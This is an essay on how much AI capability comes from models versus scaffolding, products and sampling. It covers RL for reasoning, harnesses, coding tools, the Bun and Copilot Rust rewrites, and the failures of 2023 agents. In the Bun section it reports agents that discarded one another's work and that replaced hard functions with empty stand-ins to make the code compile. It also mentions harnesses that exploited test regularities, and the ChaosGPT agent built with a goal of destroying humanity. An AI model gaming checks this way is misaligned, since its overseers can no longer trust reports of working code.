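The individual estimates are unreliable, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and the published results often allowed only a lower bound. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to publish the tests on which it looks best. The method can exaggerate a gain when extra training barely raises the score, because matching even a small improvement would then take an enormous *C*′. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for the cleaned scientific papers with majority voting, the estimated gain on one maths test was 1,200,000, which they considered implausible.

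The figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without the technique, so the gain would have looked smaller. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models from another company and got gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The new tests were less mathematical than the original ones, so the undertrained model may not explain the whole drop in the estimated gain.

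The number has other limits. A language model cannot run a chemistry experiment without a scaffold, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to adding one. Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply, since a verifier has fewer mistakes to catch once the model reasons carefully. The measure also doesn't separate abilities the model already had from those it gains through further training. Training on a large collection of scientific papers, using 10% of the original compute, surely teaches a model some mathematics it did not know. The estimates are good evidence that improvements of about this size are possible with little extra compute, but only some of that improvement comes from ability already in the original weights.

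### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The same problem arises with the reasoning models that have appeared since late 2024. Developers trained them largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This resembles the last step of InstructGPT's training, except that a program checks each final answer, so there is no need for a reward model based on human preferences. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of perhaps eight solutions to the same problem. Each gets a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which the algorithm converts into a score relative to the group:

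advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one become less likely.

This training greatly improves scores, but researchers disagree about why. It might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, the earlier models had a large elicitation overhang.

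Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With a single attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

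Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, because a model with 256 attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid throughout. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Finally, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already likely to write solutions of that kind. That check covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the counts.

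Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce but did not expand the range of problems they could solve. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger one, did expand that range. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

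Even on this account, reinforcement learning is valuable, because someone who asks a question once benefits from pass@1. To benefit from pass@256, they would need a way to recognise the one good answer among 256. Reinforcement learning would then be a way to close the capability-reliability gap, and a product built on the base model alone would still have disappointed most users.

### Can sampling replace the training?

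If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers that were already likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents such a method. It aims to sample complete answers in proportion to *p*^*α*, where *p* is the answer's probability under the base model and *α* is set to 4. This makes likely answers much more likely and almost eliminates unlikely ones.

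This differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, which applies the same kind of sharpening separately to each token. Suppose opening word A leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and opening word B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. B has a total probability of 0.6, so low-temperature sampling with *α* = 4 will choose it 84% of the time. But the most likely complete answer starts with A. Sharpening complete answers gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so A is chosen 84% of the time. In a maths problem, B might be an approach that seems promising but has no convincing way to continue.

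No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text. The program then picks a random point in the model's text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours more probable text. After ten of these steps, it moves on to the next block. The method needs no training or answer key, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

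These are the percentage scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
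| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500 the sampler gained 25 of the 29 points that reinforcement learning added. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, gained 19 of the 29. The result seems to strongly support the view that the ability was already there, but most of the apparent gain came from sampling less randomly, and the new method added only about 6 points beyond that. Later work has made the method more practical. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain, and *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 tests.

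The results were different on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and smaller Alibaba model, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%, while Karan and Du's sampler gave no consistent improvement over simpler methods. Even on MATH-500, the sampler added only 2.4 points to a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature, whereas reinforcement learning added 13.3. The sampler may have been at some disadvantage on the AIME because Zhang and colleagues limited every answer to 8,192 tokens and the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%.

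Zhang and colleagues then tried mixing the two models. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, at about 4% of positions, a program inserted the trained model's choice. The mixture solved 18.4% of the problems at the first attempt, recovering about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. Kojima and colleagues' trick also relied on a useful opening, but here the model had learned the opening during training.

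Both sides can cite this result. The base model wrote 96% of each answer, so it must have had most of the necessary skills. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other 4% came to about 250 tokens per answer that the base model would not have chosen. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at those positions instead, the score was only 14.7%. Nobody knew which tokens to insert without first doing the training. Small changes brought the ability out, but no known prompt or sampler could make those changes.

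### New problems or rare successes?

Other replies to Yue and colleagues concern the fall in pass@256. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. Further training on the problem cannot raise that figure, but it can lower pass@256 on other problems, because the model increasingly concentrates on the approaches it already uses most and loses the unusual ones that occasionally solve something difficult. Standard training spends most of its effort on problems the model already solves at least one time in eight. In one of their runs, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

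On this view, the overall decline hides some real learning. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, although more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

These results show that training can achieve more than Yue and colleagues observed, but a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore be ones the model already had but showed too rarely for the test to detect.

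Very hard problems are also difficult for GRPO itself. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by giving the model a few solutions from a teacher before the reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds they chose about 20 problems near the edge of what the model could do. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result for ordinary reinforcement learning agrees with Yue and colleagues. The 9.8-point gain does not contradict them, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model, as in distillation.

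Tasks whose steps depend on one another might be a better place to look for new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and lost one that the base model had solved. On 100 maths problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. A net gain of four questions is weak evidence for that, given that the maths results also changed by three problems in each direction.

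Longer training may matter more. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts Yue and colleagues' findings with those of ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, ProRL found a lasting expansion in what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaus on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. These could be new skills or rare habits that training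 made common.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so in principle a base model can already write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would produce one given an astronomical number of attempts, and they base their argument on results within about a thousand. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, it makes little practical difference whether training added the ability or elicited it, because a product built on the base model would almost never have succeeded at the task.

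For problems of moderate difficulty, the evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. Base models often solve them within a few hundred attempts, and changes to sampling recover part of the gain from reinforcement learning. On harder problems, no method without training comes close to reinforcement learning, and at least some training methods seem to let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Nearly all these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer and far less reinforcement learning than large AI companies can afford, so they may understate how much it adds to the best models.

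### Changing the harness and keeping the model

A harness is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing the model's weights. In August 2026 Qian and colleagues asked strong AI models to write harnesses for weaker ones. Each builder model got instructions and 195 sample questions with answers, and could write any software around the target model. They then tested the finished harness on 3,900 questions from four sets of theory-of-mind tests, which ask what characters in a story believe, want or will do. The answers often depend on whether a character saw someone move an object.

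The harnesses helped the weaker target much more. Five builders wrote harnesses for both targets, three times each. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.75, while that of Gemini-3.5-flash, a Google model, rose from 0.76 to 0.87. Almost all the stronger model's improvement came from one test set, BigToM, on which it had scored only 0.49. The harness made the stronger model worse in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and test set, but never made the weaker model worse. On one set the stronger model scored 0.98 without a harness, and extra rules and prompts were more likely to disturb a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

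Qian and colleagues interpret the gains as recovering ability that the target had but did not use reliably. The gains did tend to be largest where the target had made the most mistakes, but this is partly because a model that scores 0.98 has little room to improve. A bigger objection is that the target often wasn't answering the questions, because builders noticed regularities in the tests and wrote ordinary code to exploit them. On average, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the BigToM questions. The best harness, which scored 0.91, answered 86% of all questions this way. Another scored 0.88 without relying on the target's answers at all. Much of the improvement therefore came from the builder's reasoning, written into code, and the gains would probably be smaller on tasks with less regular questions.

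This distinction may not matter to a customer. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a harness, and GPT-5.4-mini with one often beat it. With a harness people had designed for this kind of question, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 0.939 and 0.941, so a 27-point gap between the models almost disappeared. If the work is predictable enough, a company with a cheap model and good software can match a company with a better model.

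Other comparisons from the same year suggest that many changes to a harness have little effect. Qian and colleagues had the same builders work in different programming environments, which are themselves harnesses. Moving a builder from Cursor, an independent product, to its own developer's environment changed the quality of its work by only 0.013 on average, which could easily be chance. Having one builder, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, reason for longer had a much larger effect, raising the target's average from 0.71 to 0.86. Zhai and colleagues varied the number of searches an agent could make. An agent that needs one result to know what to look up next can't make up for a missing search by retrying. But on questions that needed two independent searches, allowing more than two rounds brought no clear benefit.

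The fairest test of what was already in the model may be a comparison in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote harnesses for itself. Its score rose by between 0.17 and 0.22. It was given the 195 sample questions and their answers, but it wrote all the code itself. Harnesses written by stronger models raised its score more, but some of that gain came from what the stronger models contributed.

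## How did code generation get from demonstrations to working tools?

Programming is a useful ability to follow through successive products because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. We therefore have a fairly good record of what models could do at each date and what the products let people do with them.

### From GPT-3's web pages to Codex

In July 2020, about a month after the GPT-3 API opened, a developer named Sharif Shameem posted a video of a tool he had built on it. He described a page layout in English, and GPT-3 wrote the code that drew it. One request was for a button that looked like a watermelon. He had given the model only two worked examples. A few days later he showed a small working app made the same way. The videos spread widely, and Altman responded that the excitement was too much, because GPT-3 still had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly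 mistakes.

A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced OpenAI's Codex model and a more systematic test, a set of problems called HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. In an easy one, the function should add 1 to every number in a list. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against an average of about eight tests. The answer counts only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many published exercises.

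GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, while Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. GPT-3 could still produce the results in Shameem's videos because he gave it examples, chose what to show, and needed only a page that looked right, whereas a HumanEval function has to give the correct output on every test.

Codex's coding ability came from new training. OpenAI trained a GPT model on 159 gigabytes of Python, expecting its grasp of English to help. The model learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better. Very little of Codex's skill can therefore have been present in GPT-3, and no product built on GPT-3 in 2020 could have supplied it.

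Codex did much better with many attempts. To estimate pass@*k* for each problem, the researchers generated *n* = 200 answers, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If 10 of the 200 answers to a problem are right, pass@1 is 5% but pass@100 is 99.9%. Over the whole test, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems with 100 attempts each.

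The researchers also tried picking a single answer, using a version of Codex they had trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred. When they had no tests and chose the answer with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Choosing by the model's confidence captured only about a sixth of the gain from sampling, so a useful product needed some other way to separate good code from bad.

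### Why Copilot could work with an unreliable model

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, about a week before OpenAI published the Codex paper. Copilot worked inside the code editor and used a version of Codex. As the programmer typed, it sent the nearby code to the model and displayed the likely continuation in grey. The programmer decided whether to use each suggestion, pressing Tab to accept it or typing something else to dismiss it. Programmers didn't have to learn to write prompts, because half-finished code is already a good prompt for a model that continues text.

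The first version of GitHub Copilot used only code from the file that the programmer was editing. GitHub later added pieces of code from other open files, and reported in 2023 that this made programmers accept 5% more suggestions. Showing the model the code after the cursor as well as before it raised acceptance by 10%. Adding code from open files required only better software around the model, while using the code after the cursor also required a model that had learned to fill gaps.

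Code completion can be useful despite frequent errors because a bad suggestion wastes little time. GitHub reported in 2023 that programmers accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. At that rate, if reading a suggestion takes two seconds and an accepted one saves ten seconds of typing, programmers save an average of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 second per suggestion, even though they reject 70% of them.

The model was much less likely to get a whole program right than a single function. If a program needs five functions, each as hard as an average HumanEval problem, and the model has an independent 28.8% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right 0.2% of the time. Even within a single function, the Codex researchers found that the success rate fell by a factor of two or three for each extra operation in the description. A product that promised complete programs in 2021 would have mostly delivered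 broken ones, however good its interface.

Programmers checking Copilot's code could also miss security mistakes, which are easy to overlook at a glance. Researchers at New York University had Copilot complete code in 89 situations where such a mistake was likely, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Many people still found Copilot worth using. GitHub said that 1.2 million developers used it during the year-long preview. It went on general sale on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month and had about 400,000 subscribers a month later.

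### A prototype that played music

Over the next two years, coding products began to handle larger tasks. In 2023 the start-up Anysphere released Cursor, a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code editor. Because Anysphere controlled the whole editor, it could have the model search a project for relevant code and change several files in response to one request. Cursor relied mostly on other companies' models, so it improved when those models did. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that after a few days with Cursor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of his programming consisted of writing requests in English and reviewing the changes.

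Cherny joined Anthropic the following month. He worked in a very small group called Labs, at a company that had not been sure it wanted to make products. He told Platformer that he wanted to learn how to use the Anthropic API and built the simplest thing he could, a program that ran in a terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands. This saved him from designing an interface. He asked it what music he was listening to, and Claude wrote a short script to query his music player in AppleScript, a language Cherny doesn't know. He would not have thought to answer the question with code. He posted a recording to his colleagues and got two reactions.

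The prototype spread anyway, first among the people who sat near Cherny. According to Platformer, he worked on it for a couple of months before the first internal release, and 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it that day. Within a few weeks, he recalled, much of the company was using it daily. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview on 24 February 2025, with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made it generally available that May with the Claude 4 models. Claude Code's annualised revenue reached $1 billion by November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

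The early enthusiasm is good evidence of a product overhang, because Anthropic's engineers already had editors with AI completion and many chose a crude terminal program instead. Anthropic's tests also suggest that Cherny was too harsh when he called fancy autocomplete the best that 3.5 Sonnet could do. In October 2024 the company released an upgraded version and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. With a simple scaffold that provided a command line and a file editor, the model fixed 49% of them, up from 33% for the June version.

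That upgrade also complicates the story, because the model improved while Cherny was building the prototype. Anthropic's staff may have had even better models to try. And the terminal tool was less novel than he remembered. Since 2023, an open-source program called Aider had let programmers edit whole projects from a terminal, using GPT-4 and later Claude, but it never became nearly as popular. Claude Code gave the model more freedom to explore a project and run commands by itself, but it also had a better model and a large company's backing.

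### Building for a model that doesn't exist yet

Some companies design products that current models cannot run well. In a conversation with Cherny for Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, the chief technology officer of the finance company Ramp, advised building for what models will be able to do in three to six months, because a product designed for today's model may be out of date when it ships. His team had repeatedly built scaffolding to make up for a model's weaknesses, then removed it when a newer model made it unnecessary.

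This advice fits poorly with product overhang, because a product designed for the model expected in six months has to wait for that model. But both ideas can apply to the same tool. Claude Code was useful for small jobs with its first model, and the same design became useful for much larger ones as the models improved. Cherny told Platformer that he has to recalibrate every month.

Spotify's experience shows both effects in one system. In another of Anthropic's *Office Hours* interviews, its chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, told Cherny about Honk, an agent that updates code across thousands of the company's repositories. At first, engineers gave a model some code and asked for the change in one go, which mostly failed. They then added a judge, a second use of a model to check whether each change did what they had intended. Gustavsson recalled the success rate rising from between 20% and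 30% to 80%. Spotify removed the judge once models and agent software had improved enough. Better scaffolding had given the company a working product early, but newer models would eventually have provided much of the same improvement.

Gustavsson also said his own programming changed with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Before that, he said, the tools had been a smart autocomplete, and afterwards he could give them real problems. About two months before the release, Cherny had told him that nobody would be using a conventional code editor by the end of the year. Gustavsson privately thought this was crazy, but he later stopped using one himself. Cherny agreed that the shift was fast. Until then, the model had written 70% or 80% of Cherny's code and he had finished the rest in an editor. Claude Code had already been on sale for months, so the timing is probably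 explained by the better model.

### What happened to Claude Code's instructions

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product sends to the model with every request, offers a more direct way to see how much the scaffold contributes. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

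The report is accurate, but the cut applies only to the newer models, and Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Guidance on code review and verification is now in separate files, called skills, that the model opens when it needs them. Instructions about tools are now in the tools' descriptions. Anthropic did remove other rules, including one against writing comments in code by default, which was there because older models often wrote incorrect comments. Under the new prompt, Claude is supposed to match the surrounding code and decide for itself whether to add comments.

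The prompt's earlier history suggests that the change in the model mattered. When Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the prompt shrank only from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Many of the instructions were apparently still useful then. By July 2026, newer models could do without them, at least on coding tests. Shihipar explained that some of the original rules were meant to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files. An average score on a coding test might not reveal whether those had become more likely.

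### Two rewrites in 2026

Programmers have long considered it a bad idea to rewrite a large program in a new language, because it takes a team months or years and users see little benefit. In 2026 two companies used agents to do such rewrites.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was written in Zig, which leaves the programmer to decide when to release memory, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

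He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the answers down as a guide. Next he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first full draft did not work, so the copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then every failing test, until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

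Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions. Early on, the agents ran commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He read a lot of the code himself, though he could not have read all of it closely. The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the new version fixed 128 old ones. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

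The project depended heavily on Sumner, and Willison (2026) fairly described it as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, warned businesses against generalising from it, since Sumner knew the program better than anyone else. Lichtenberg also reported that the project took six days and used Opus 4.8. Sumner, whose own account is more detailed and probably more reliable, wrote that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work.

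GitHub's project was slower and more conventional. AI agents wrote more than 800,000 lines of Rust to replace the TypeScript software that runs Copilot's agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, replaced one component at a time while the team released 135 new versions (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). The rewrite consisted of 128 separate sets of changes (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026).

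| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Main human role | One engineer designed and monitored the process | One engineer led it, spending about three weeks of his own time |
| Help from others | Little described before the merge | Teammates reviewed the work and connected it to other software |
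| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

GitHub advertised its port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considered this true only in a narrow sense because of the work Toub's teammates did, and noted that no human had read all 800,000 lines. The estimates in the last row are guesses by the engineers who led the projects, at companies that sell coding agents. Neither company would necessarily have paid for the human version. Sumner said the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one by one, and the summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

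Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex says the old program acts as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions, and on Linux they made about 1.4 million checks. Codex had needed someone to pick the right answer out of a hundred, but the test suite replaced much of that human checking for Bun. A new product has no old program to serve as a specification, and tests can't show whether a feature should exist or whether a screen is pleasant to use. Cherny has said that the kind of coding he does is solved, but he told Platformer that coding is not yet solved for customers with very large and complicated programs.

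### How much was the product and how much was the model?

The move from GPT-3 to Codex was almost entirely an improvement in the model. Copilot, in contrast, depended heavily on its design, because the same model would have been nearly useless to anyone who wanted finished programs. But Copilot appeared at almost the same time as Codex. A product can therefore be essential even when there is little product overhang, since overhang depends on how much time passes between a model gaining an ability and a product letting people use it.

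Claude Code is the best evidence that the public had to wait for a coding tool that models could already support. If the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good enough, the wait was four months. Counting from the original June 2024 version gives eight months, but that is probably too long, because that version was a good deal weaker and Aider and Cursor already offered part of what Claude Code did.

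Most of the progress after that seems to have come from better models. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's scores rose from 49% in October 2024 to 62% with the model that launched alongside Claude Code, and to 81% with Opus 4.5. Spotify discarded its judge and Anthropic shortened its prompt, which also suggests that good models need less help. Credit for the Bun port is harder to divide between the model and the product. Sumner said he would have had to write his own harness if Claude Code had not recently gained a feature for coordinating dozens of agents, so the product saved him a lot of work. Someone with his skills could probably have built that harness, but he could not have built the model, Fable 5.

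A direct test would give the same jobs to the 2026 version of Claude Code running 3.5 Sonnet and to Cherny's first prototype running Fable 5. The prototype with the newer model would probably do better on a hard bug. But on a port like Bun's, where 64 agents had to avoid undoing one another's work, the prototype would be a serious handicap even with the better model.

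## Why did the autonomous agents of 2023 fail, and what made later ones work?

With Copilot, a programmer decided whether to accept each suggestion. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists tried to have a model do whole jobs by itself. On 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop. Around the same time, an investor named Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, a similar but shorter program. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, and many people thought GPT-4 could already work autonomously and had lacked only the software to do so. Agents that large numbers of people found useful for general work arrived almost two years later and ran on newer models.

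### How the loop worked

A user of AutoGPT gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program sent these to GPT-4 with a list of available commands, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code. It requested a reply containing some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. The program ran the command, added the result to the next request and repeated the process. By default the user had to approve each command, but could switch this off.

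Most customers could send GPT-4 only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at once, so the record of a long job did not fit. AutoGPT therefore stored earlier results outside the model and retrieved the ones that seemed most relevant to the current step.

BabyAGI kept a to-do list. The model carried out the first task in one request, suggested new tasks based on the result in a second, and reordered the list in a third. The original version had no web access or other tools, so if the task was to research a market, the model could only write what such research might find.

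People used AutoGPT to compare headphones, summarise the news and write code. One user created ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people.

### How the agents broke down

AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same subtask. Developers blamed its memory, because once a result had dropped out of the context, the model might have no record of having done the work. The agent also relied on its own feedback, so if it misread a web page, the mistake went into the next request as though it were a fact. A person using a chatbot could have corrected it. When a Wired journalist asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

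Every step cost money whether or not the agent achieved anything. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. At those rates, a step with 7,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost $0.27, so 50 such steps cost $13.50.

AutoGPT itself was partly to blame. In November 2023, researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT published GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People answered 92% of them correctly. AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered about 14% of the easiest questions and less than 1% of the medium ones. When a person chose suitable plugins for GPT-4, it answered about 30% and 10%. AutoGPT was evidently worse than a person at choosing tools, but even with a person's help, GPT-4 failed most of the easiest questions.

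### Why small error rates ruin long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

P(success) = *p*^*n*

| Success rate per step | Over 20 steps | Over 50 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | About 69 steps |
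| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | About 693 steps |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, someone checking every step would barely notice, but an unsupervised agent could handle tasks about five times as long with the same overall success rate. Steady progress in a model can therefore make agents seem to start working suddenly.

The formula assumes that the agent never repairs its mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share *r* of them, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that is right 95% of the time and repairs four mistakes in five has a 1% chance of a lasting error at each step, which raises its success over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. Making a fifth as many mistakes would raise it by the same amount. Learning to recover doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

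It is also doubtful that an agent's errors are independent of each other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit evaluator METR keeps updated, gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended heavily on the task, as well as on bad luck.

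When errors cluster in certain tasks, an agent completes more tasks than its average accuracy per step would suggest. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, for an average of about 95%. Over 20 steps, it succeeds on 98% of the first group and 12% of the second, or 55% overall, compared with 36% if every step had a 95% chance of being right. A customer who knew which tasks were in which group could use the agent for the first group with some confidence.

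### Measuring reliability apart from capability

An agent that can do a task may not do it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor called this capability-reliability gap a major barrier to building useful agents, in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They have since tried to measure it with others at Princeton. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all.

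One of them, outcome consistency, shows why an average score is not enough. The researchers ran each task five times. If *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1, while an agent that solves each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first agent's failures are easy to plan around, because they always occur on the same tasks.

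Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newer models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent. They handled tool errors well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still make them fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models had more ways of approaching a task.

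The newer agents could still be much more useful than the older ones, because the study's measures are separate from accuracy by design. An agent could go from solving 20% of tasks to solving 80% and get much the same consistency score, though a customer would call it far more reliable. The study also used one scaffold for each benchmark and did not include products such as Claude Code. Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

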